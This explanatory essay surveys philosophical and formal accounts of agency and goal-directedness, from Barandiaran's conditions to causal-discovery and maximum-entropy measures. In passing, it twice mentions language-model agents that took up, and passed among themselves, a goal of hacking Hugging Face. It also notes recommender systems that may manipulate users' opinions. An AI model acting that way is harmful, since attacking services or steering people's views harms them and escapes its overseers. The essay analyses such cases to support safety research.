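Many biologists think agency existed long before anyone could describe it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) calls it a seemingly real and general characteristic of living things, and gives the example of an immune cell that chases and engulfs a zigzagging bacterium. The foundation adds that there is no widely accepted theory of what agency is.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions for agency. The first is *individuality*, which means that the system sets its own boundary with its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually rebuilding its membrane and the chemistry inside. They argue that if an observer had to draw the boundary, a second observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on forever.

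The second is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Then they considered statistical measures of influence. These can hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, because the two events are physically almost identical except for a split second at the start. Their solution is to look for changes in the terms of the interaction:

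$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its surroundings, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not. During some period $T$, the system changes one of the conditions, $p$, as the diver does by leaving the ground, and the surroundings typically don't.

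The third condition is *normativity*, meaning the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A bacterium can fail to reach food, and will die if it keeps failing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The table shows how the paper classifies five cases, of which it counts only the last as an agent.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Meets a norm of its own? |
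|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tree is clearly an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, though Davidson's can barely describe it. Its living parts maintain one another, and it opens and closes the pores in its leaves in ways that help it survive. The thermostat fails because its parts don't maintain one another and someone else chose its target temperature. The language-model agent fails for the same reasons, since a company keeps its computers running and nothing in it decays if it does a task badly. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, so a program that had to earn the money for its own computing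 or stop running would come closer to being one.

The account explains why bacteria and trees seem to have a stake in what they do. It is less helpful for predicting what an AI system might do, because a program can pursue a goal skilfully without having any stake in it. For example, the language-model agents that took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face did not need to succeed to survive. The infinite regress is also a weaker objection to Dennett than it looks, because he thinks the patterns are there whether or not anyone looks for them. It would refute the view that things become agents when an observer says so.

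In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) makes the strongest claim that agency belongs to systems themselves. He argues that self-maintaining systems have their own form of causality, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

### Agency as a list of features

People who build software have tended to use checklists. In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. In Wilson and colleagues' summary, a weak agent is a computer system with four properties:

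- It runs independently (*autonomy*).
- It communicates with people (*social ability*).
- It perceives and responds (*reactivity*).
- It pursues goals instead of only reacting (*pro-activeness*).

A strong agent also has features that we usually attribute to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion.

A language-model agent easily meets the weak definition. The thermostat is independent and reactive, but it isn't social in any useful sense, and it's debatable whether it pursues a goal. The tree isn't software, so the definition wasn't meant for it. The strong definition is harder to apply because it uses terms that Davidson and Dennett disagree about. Wilson and colleagues say that AI researchers adopted the weak definition and concentrated on autonomy and goals. They object that autonomy has several dimensions, so a robot might need no help in a factory but a lot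 in a busy street. They would rather require a system's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable, and they model this with active inference, a theory from neuroscience.

Chai and Railton expect different systems to have different profiles of their seven capacities. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost nothing beyond a fixed response to a stimulus, and the thermostat has little more. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has low levels of the capacities but some claim to be an agent. A language model that only answers prompts is more limited than an agent built on the same model. The agent might look up film times, consider your tastes and buy a ticket without further instructions. People still choose the final goals of most such systems, which keeps their autonomy low, but Chai and Railton don't think having goals set from outside rules out agency.

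A profile of capacities avoids a pointless argument over whether the vacuum cleaner is *really* an agent, but someone still has to decide when a capacity is present. Chai and Railton distinguish the larva and the vacuum cleaner from drifting sand and dust partly because being organised around a task best explains how the first two behave. Applying this test requires a way to compare explanations.

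### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* is a system that one describes by the goal it pursues. The calculation compares how well the two kinds of description predict what a system does:

1. List possible devices, give each a starting weight, and calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each one. The weighted average is $M_d$.
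2. List possible goals, and work out the best actions for each goal in the given environment.
3. Assume that an agent takes a best action most of the time and makes a mistake with some fixed probability. Average over the goals and the possible rates of error to get $M_g$, the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent.
4. Start with even odds and apply Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

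$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

For example, if the behaviour has a probability of 1/100 under the agent descriptions and 1/900 under the device descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is 90%.

On this view, a falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat could be described as either a device or an agent, since "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looks like an agent even though it only reacts to the current position. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, whereas a full mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers. A language-model agent should look like an agent for the same reason, at least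 when it is working on a clear task.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach each of the balloons. The possible devices chose a move from the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different fixed rules. Their figures imply the following odds:

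| Path | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device, although one might have said that it wanted to avoid them. Surprisingly, the clumsy route to a balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach, so there is more behaviour for the goal to explain. The figure therefore measures how confident an observer should be that a system is an agent. It doesn't measure how much of an agent the system is, so it can't be used to rank systems on a scale from thermostats to people.

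The method also shows that the result depends on the observer's list of possible agents. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If the agents on the list could switch goals, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. If they had to keep one goal throughout, the odds for the same path were about a trillion to 1 that it was a device.

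A complete list of devices wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose an observer with unlimited computing power, much like Dennett's Martians, lists every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. One of these programs is a general planner, which takes any goal and works out what to do. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device made up of the planner plus a goal, and this adds at most the length of the planner to the description. So there is a limit to how strongly any behaviour can count as evidence for "agent" over "device", however long the observer watches.

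One can instead penalise devices for the computing time they use. But agent descriptions incur no penalty for planning, so everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This might work well in practice, but nothing about the observed system determines whether the penalty should be doubled or tripled. They call the resulting probability subjective, and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

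### Four choices that an observer has to make

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They split the last of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into two, and argue that applying any of the resulting four requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*.

- *Individuality.* A person using a stick can be one system with the stick or a separate one. For a program that learns from reward, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on which.
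- *Source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. One way to decide such cases is to map which variables affect which, but including different variables can make an agent appear or disappear.
- *Normativity.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having exactly that goal. More generally, a system that gets zero reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any action, so every possible behaviour is consistent with that reward. To rule out empty goals, one needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
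- *Adaptivity.* A working thermostat adapts if any change of output in response to input counts as adapting. It doesn't if adapting means changing its rule, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature.

The argument about goals is the most convincing of these, because it applies to everything that has outputs, and the triangle that changed course is an actual case of it. The argument about adaptivity mostly shows that the word has two meanings. Once you say which you mean, the thermostat either adapts or it doesn't. The argument about individuality shows that several boundaries are often plausible, which Barandiaran and colleagues already accepted for artefacts. They think a living cell is different because it produces its own boundary, and the example of the stick doesn't refute this.

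Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they haven't ruled out good reasons to prefer one frame to another. They say it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they mention predictive power as a candidate. They also say they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a proof.

### Relative without being arbitrary

A realist about agency can reply that a quantity may depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, like velocity. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is objectively 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground.

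Agency resembles velocity in that it can be calculated objectively once a frame of reference is fixed. For Orseau and colleagues, the frame consists of the lists of possible devices and goals and the weights given to them. Anyone who uses the same lists and weights will get the same odds that a system is an agent rather than a device. But agency seems to lack a simple rule for converting between frames, whereas velocities at everyday speeds can be converted by adding the relative velocity of the frames. If you have the odds for agents with one goal and want them for agents that can switch goals, you have to recalculate from the system's observed path.

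All steadily moving observers also agree on some facts about motion, such as whether the train is braking. Nobody has shown that all reasonable frames agree on anything comparable about agency. The theorem that limits the effect of choosing a different reference machine doesn't help much. With the complete list of programs, the evidence for agency can't exceed a fixed number of bits, so a change of machine could cancel it.

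Agency also differs from velocity in that some frames for describing it predict much better than others, while physics gives no reason to prefer the train's frame to the ground's. For the triangle that changed course, models of an agent that could switch goals predicted the path far better than models of a device, and models of an agent with one goal did worst. That is a good reason to say that the triangle behaved like an agent that changed its goal. Which frame predicts best still depends on how much computation the observer can do, as the Martian example shows.

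Agency may be more like toxicity, which depends on the species and the dose. Chocolate can kill a dog in amounts that would not harm a person, and neither species is the correct one to judge it by. But whether a certain amount will kill a certain dog is a fact that people can discover and get wrong. Similarly, whether a system counts as an agent may depend on where we draw its boundary, which rival explanations we consider and how much computation we allow. Once these are settled, the answer is a fact about the system.

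For language-model agents, the boundary is probably the most important of the three. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent set the goal and others received it. The goal came from outside if we draw the boundary around one of the receiving agents, but from inside if we draw it around the whole group. Both descriptions are correct, but a developer would learn little about the group's goals by testing each agent separately.

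## Can an agent be recognised by how it responds to changes in the world?

Orseau and colleagues' calculation uses only what a system actually did, but a system can do the right thing by accident. Suppose a stone happens to be the best size for blocking a pipe. Nobody thinks the stone is an agent, and it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. A firm that charges the most profitable price for its product, by contrast, would change the price if its customers began to care more about cost.

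*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. Testing this means changing what an action leads to while leaving everything else alone, so the definition needs a precise way to describe causes.

### Causes and interventions

A *causal graph* shows variables as points and direct causes as arrows between them. For example, an arrow runs from fire to smoke. The variables with arrows into a variable are its *parents*, and each variable has a mechanism, a rule (possibly random) that determines its value from theirs. The probability of any combination of values is the product of one term for each variable:

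$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

An intervention replaces one of these terms and leaves the others unchanged. Levine illustrates this with a smoke machine. Suppose a building has a 1% chance of being on fire, and smoke appears 90% of the time when there is a fire and 1% of the time when there isn't. If you see smoke, the probability of a fire rises to about 48%. If you make the smoke yourself with a machine, the probability stays at 1%, because you have changed the mechanism for smoke but not the one for fire.

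A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph in which each variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker knows at the time. The diagram leaves out the mechanism for each decision, which the decision-maker's policy supplies.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

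This calculation is easy because we already know that the mouse's choice is a decision and that the mouse's aim is to get the cheese. With an unfamiliar system, we want to find out both.

### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that determines the ordinary variable's value. In the mouse example, the mechanism variables represent the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is, and how often the cheese is on each side.

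The test for agency changes mechanisms rather than ordinary variables, because a system can adapt only to changes it can find out about. Making the ice slipperier on every trial changes a mechanism, and a mouse that learns from earlier trials can change its decision rule in response. Picking up the mouse once and putting it on the left changes only a variable, its position on that occasion, and the mouse has no chance to prepare.

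The procedure has four steps:

1. *Find out what responds to what.* Hold all the variables fixed except two, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other changes. If the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing left becomes better and the mouse switches. It also switches if the cheese is usually on the left. So arrows run to its decision rule from both the ice and the cheese's location.
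2. *Separate ends from means.* Cut a variable's effects on whatever comes after it, and see if the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing in the graph comes after getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse still responds.
3. *Check that the response depends on consequences.* Cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If it was changing its rule in order to get cheese, it should now ignore the cheese's location, because its choice makes no difference.
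4. *Label the variables.* If an arrow between mechanisms passes both checks, the variable at its head is a decision and the variable at its tail is a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The procedure correctly identifies the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the mouse's position as neither. It finds no agent in the blocked pipe, because no mechanism responds to the pipe's width.

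Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure always recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation, including after every intervention. Another is that only decisions respond in the way that steps 2 and 3 test for. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can locate ideal agents, but not that everything they pick out in the real world is an ideal agent. If any of the assumptions fails, the procedure can still find decisions that adapt to the changes made, but it may also identify decisions where there are none.

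The procedure can also miscount agents. It treats a robot and a human as a single agent if they share the same utility, and it can miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only because another agent adapts to its policy.

The method has exposed a mistake in a safety argument. Systems that recommend content might push people towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, and concluded from an influence diagram that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually fit such models to data on past users' behaviour. If people's opinions started to respond differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy trained on them. The system would then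 adapt to how it influences people, which the original diagram didn't show.

### Does the thermostat include its designer?

A thermostat rewired to an air conditioner keeps following its original rule even as the room gets colder, so by itself it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known it would control an air conditioner, they would have built it to switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore form a system that does adapt, and that system is an agent.

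They say the same about most systems trained by reward. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished network's policy is fixed. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This seems right about the bottle cap. A cap doesn't change shape to fit a wider bottle, but its manufacturer would make a wider cap. The ball in a valley has no designer to include, and it would roll down the slope even if the bottom were on fire. The tree would presumably keep bending towards light if light began to harm it, but natural selection might favour trees that bent away.

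We can avoid choosing whether to include the creator by asking how quickly a system adapts. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. The thermostat would take as long to adapt to rewiring as its designers take to redesign it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues would also measure how well a system performs after a change, how many changes to its environment it can cope with, and how many new goals it can take on. These measures are more informative than a yes or no. Speed also matters for safety, because people have much less time to react to a system that adapts within minutes than to one that needs retraining.

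The verdict also depends on which variables are in the graph. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
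| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each row is defensible, because someone did decide to make that thermometer to get correct readings. But without the blueprint, the designer's adaptability appears to belong to the thermometer. An experimenter who finds a "decision" therefore still has to work out who or what is making it.

Language-model agents raise a further difficulty. If you tell one that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it may stop using the command even though nobody has retrained it. You could say that it adapted its policy, or that it followed a fixed policy that takes such messages into account. Which description is right depends on what counts as a mechanism, and Kenton and colleagues leave that to whoever builds the graph.

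### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that whether Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent depends on how the modeller draws the graph. Suppose a mouse always goes to the side where the cheese is. The procedure finds an agent if the modeller treats the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, although the mouse behaves identically in both cases.

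Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, needs no mechanism variables and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It is based on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. To apply it:

1. Choose which variables are the decisions and what utility function they might be optimizing.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes as little as possible about the system beyond the goal, and it allows for systems that pursue the goal badly.
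3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts the system's behaviour, and calculate how much better it does than guessing at random.

For a single choice among $n$ options, this gives

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $s$ is what the system observes and $d$ is what it does. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is a noisy maximizer of the utility function $U$. When $\beta$ is zero, this policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ increases, it picks the better option more reliably. When $\beta$ is negative, it favours the worse option.

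Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. Random guessing gives each move probability ½, which scores −1 bit. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best-fitting prediction gives that move probability 1 and scores 0. This is 1 bit better than random guessing, so the mouse gets 1 bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting prediction gives that move probability 0.8 and scores an average of 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, so the mouse gets about 0.28 bits.

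| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score of the best-fitting prediction | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.72 | 0.28 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 1 bit |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two rows are 0.69 and 0.19.)

The last row is intentional, though it may look like a mistake. A mouse that never goes to the cheese must be responding to it, since a mouse moving at random would go there half the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

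The sign distinguishes a working thermostat, connected to a heater, from the rewired one, connected to an air conditioner. Suppose that switching on or off always leaves the room either nearer to the target temperature or further from it. The working thermostat always picks the nearer result, and the rewired one always picks the further result. The unsigned measure gives both 1 bit, so it treats them as equally goal-directed towards the target. The signed measure gives them 1 and −1.

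MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by any number except zero, makes no difference. The best-fitting $\beta$ changes to compensate.
- The score is never negative, and the most it can be is the sum of $\log_2 n$ over all the decisions. A system that makes 20 two-way choices can score up to 20 bits, so a higher score may just mean that there was more behaviour to observe.
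- If the decisions can't affect the utility, the score is zero.

The utility function is often unknown, but one can try many functions of some chosen variables and report the highest score. The variables must not be the system's own actions, because any system that behaves predictably perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards it for doing whatever it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

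They also prove that an observer doesn't always have to wait for distant outcomes to detect a system's goal-directedness. If a system's actions affect next month only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next month's. The proof gives each possible state tomorrow a utility equal to the expected utility of the next month that follows from it, so any policy has the same expected utility under both utility functions.

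### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the player one square further up than intended. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, they replaced between 10% and 90% of an optimal player's moves with random ones. Its goal-directedness towards the actual reward fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01. When they instead used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. (These figures use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

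In the other experiment, the player made no random moves, but the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives a lower score because more policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the player was trying. The small rise at four squares goes against this pattern. The scores in the last column stay high because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does. With a single goal square, the score in the last column is lower than the one for the actual reward, probably because the search missed the best explanation. MacDermott and colleagues warn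 that their method may find only a lower bound.

With one goal square, an optimal player scored 37.8 for the actual reward, but a player that made 10% of its moves at random scored 2.4. A likely reason is that the model assumes a noisy maximizer, which rarely makes disastrous mistakes, whereas a player moving at random beside a cliff makes them as often as harmless ones. The best-fitting $\beta$ has to be low to allow for the falls, and the model then predicts the good moves badly too. So a system can pursue a goal almost all the time and still get a low score if its few mistakes are disastrous.

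Like Orseau and colleagues' odds, the score measures evidence. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. They also note that the calculation requires running different policies in the environment, and may be impossible in practice for complicated systems. They add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

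### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three cases that they think raise technical problems for MacDermott and colleagues' definition.

In the first case, there is no cheese in the grid. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is optimal, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But by MacDermott and colleagues' third property, the mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal only because none of them is goal-directed at all, since the same scale gives 1 bit to a mouse that always chooses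 the side with the cheese. The example does show that a hungry mouse and an indifferent one score the same when there is no cheese, so a test that distinguishes them has to include some.

The next case is a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the third property may already rule it out. The limit on the score certainly does, because a stone has only one option and $\log_2 1$ is zero.

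They rely more on the example of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choice "affects" the utility seems to depend on how we describe the situation, because left and right might lead to different places that are equally good. If the graph includes those places, there is a path from the choice to the utility, and the third property as stated no longer applies. But its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is to choose at random, so random guessing is the only prediction available and the score is zero however we draw the graph. A mouse that preferred one route to the other would have a different utility function, which may deserve a different score.

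Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether the mouse would accept cream cheese, or legal ownership of the cheese. If every trial offers cheddar, "it wants cheddar" and "it wants cheese" predict the same behaviour and get the same score.

MacDermott and colleagues could reply that more varied trials would separate the two. Suppose that half the trials offer cheddar and half offer mozzarella, and that the mouse always goes to the cheddar but moves at random when offered mozzarella. It then reaches cheese in 75% of trials, which gives "it wants cheese" a score of about 0.19 bits. "It wants cheddar" predicts the cheddar trials perfectly and the mozzarella trials no better than chance, so it scores 0.5 bits, and the measure correctly favours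 it.

This works for any distinction that someone thinks to test, but some will always remain untested. Perhaps the mouse wants only cheddar from a white plate. The objection therefore applies to the claim to have found *the* goal of a system, but not to the claim that one goal predicts better than another in a given set of trials. The practical danger is an untested distinction that matters later, such as whether a network that learned to reach red doors has the goal of reaching doors or red things.

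Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they choose at the same moment. Each choice now depends on the other, so the arrows in the causal graph form a loop, and the formula for multiplying probabilities along them no longer works. If the mice compete, each may also have to guess whether the other is bluffing. Methods from game theory can sometimes find a solution, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

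The loop comes partly from how the example is described. If the mice choose simultaneously, neither can see the other's choice. If they react to each other's earlier moves, the arrows run forwards in time and don't form a loop. MacDermott and colleagues could also measure one mouse at a time by treating the other's policy as part of its environment. They would need to know how the measured mouse behaves in each situation, but wouldn't have to solve the game. However, the score might change as soon as the other mouse changed its policy. Kenton and colleagues do allow loops between mechanisms, so their graphs can show two decision rules adapting to each other. But their procedure can miscount the agents in Rajcic and Søgaard's cooperative version, in which both mice benefit if either finds the cheese. If the graph represents this shared benefit by a single utility, the procedure counts the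 two mice as one agent.

### Looking for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can tell which goal a system has from either its behaviour or its internal workings. They argue that different systems could implement the same goal in completely different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might have learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese.

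Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained a probe to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they grant that their choice of probe may explain the result.

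The result doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. The networks only sorted points, so "goal" here just means the task each was trained on. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a finished network of this kind has no goal for a probe to find. The weights also completely determine how a network sorts points. If the two tasks require different sorting, the weights must therefore contain information about the task, and one could recover it by giving the network some points and looking at its answers. If the same dividing line works for both tasks, there was no difference to find.

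Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment shows that two kinds of probe couldn't identify a task from the raw weights of very simple classifiers. The probes that found plans in chess and Sokoban networks used activations instead, and researchers checked them by intervention. The experiment is a fair reason not to expect one probe to recognise a goal in any network, but it casts little doubt on the chess and Sokoban findings.

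### Measuring across changed worlds

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures may be practical tools if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already say that their own score depends heavily on the choice of variables. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call it a measure of a system's goals or of how well a model fits the system.

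Rajcic and Søgaard would observe what AI systems do in realistic simulations, including whether they persist and how they respond to norms, instead of looking for goals. They acknowledge the objection that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations didn't cover. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as persistence, and it's hard to see how to do that without some idea of what the system is persisting at.

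Simulations would, however, be a good place to combine the two formal approaches. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating their score across interventions, to separate goals that keep predicting behaviour from those that just happened to fit, but they leave this to future work. Suppose, for example, that the thermostat controls a heater in half the trials and an air conditioner in the other half, with equal stakes in both. It brings the room nearer to the target temperature only half the time, so its score falls from 1 bit to 0. A person who knew which machine was connected and worked the switch by hand would still score 1 bit.

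## What do theorems about ideal agents tell us about real ones?

The methods for finding agents and measuring goal-directedness assume that an agent at least roughly maximizes expected utility. The usual reason for expecting this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives it from four conditions on an agent's preferences. More recent theorems start from an agent's success at various tasks and derive what the agent must know. All these theorems describe ideal agents, so they apply to a real system only as far as it meets their conditions.

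### Four axioms and a money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference. If a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, some gamble between winning and losing is exactly as good as a certain draw.
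- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

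The utilities come from the agent's own choices. For example, if a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, then a draw has utility ½ for a player who is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing.

The standard argument for transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences can lose all its money. Suppose a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Athens, and will pay a dealer £1 to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. Starting with a ticket to Athens, she pays £1 for Cairo, £1 for Berlin and £1 for Athens. She is now £3 poorer with the same ticket, and the dealer can repeat the trades until she has no money left. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah describes the general claim behind such arguments, which is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a strategy for which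 some alternative never does worse and in some situation certainly does better.

This argument is less convincing for completeness. Suppose someone can't compare a job in Rome with a job in Oslo, and a small pay rise for the Rome job doesn't help her decide. She might give up the Rome job with the rise for Oslo, then give up Oslo for the Rome job without the rise, and end up worse off. But she can prevent this, even though her preferences remain incomplete, by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up.

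Real agents also can't do the calculations the theory requires. Levine calls its assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, since an agent would have to update its beliefs exactly and compare an enormous number of possible futures.

### Does every behaviour maximize something?

Shah objects that the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour. As AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it actually did above every other history. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence. The traveller who paid £3 to make three exchanges is also a maximizer if making those exchanges is what she wants most.

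One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If the traveller cares only about which ticket and how much money she ends up with, going round in a circle leaves her worse off. Another reply is to require that the utility function be short. This excludes the robot's utility function for the same reason that Yudkowsky's condition excludes a mind that wanted one particular sequence of coin flips. Both restrictions are sensible, but neither is among the four axioms, so anyone who uses them has to justify them for the system in question.

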